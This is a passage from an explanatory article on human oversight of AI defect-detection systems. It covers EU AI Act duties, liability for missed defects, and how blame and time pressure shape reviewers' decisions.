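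Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would make it justify the use, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. He does not conclude that organizations should simply remove the reviewer. A factory doesn't need public approval for a scratch detector, but the demand for evidence is reasonable. Draft Annex 22 already requires some of this evidence. Its requirements to measure the old process and monitor the operator would have exposed the false assumption in the example, provided the manufacturer tested the operator on defects that the model misses.

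### Who is liable for a missed defect?

Articles 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers, and a provider that violates Article 14 risks a substantial fine. Neither article makes an employee personally liable for overlooking a defect, but the reviewer could still face dismissal or, in a serious case, prosecution for negligence, depending on national law. An injured customer would normally claim against the manufacturer, which can be liable under EU product-liability law for a defective product even if nobody was careless.

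The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns organizations against using a human overseer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The prospect of blame can also change how people review. If a manager questions every override but never asks about accepted verdicts, the reviewer's safest choice is to agree with the model.

Records of each decision can protect a reviewer, for example by showing that they had only four seconds per image. They could also be used to blame the reviewer if they name the person who reviewed a cracked part but not who set the line speed. After the East Palestine derailment, the NTSB examined the equipment and the railway's procedures as well as the individual analyst's role.

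A single miss is weak evidence of negligence. A reviewer who upholds 90% of correct flags does well by the standards of many experiments but still clears one in ten of the defective parts the system flags. Before blaming the reviewer for a miss, an employer or a court would need to know how long the reviewer had for each part, what the screen showed, and how often other trained inspectors miss the same defect.
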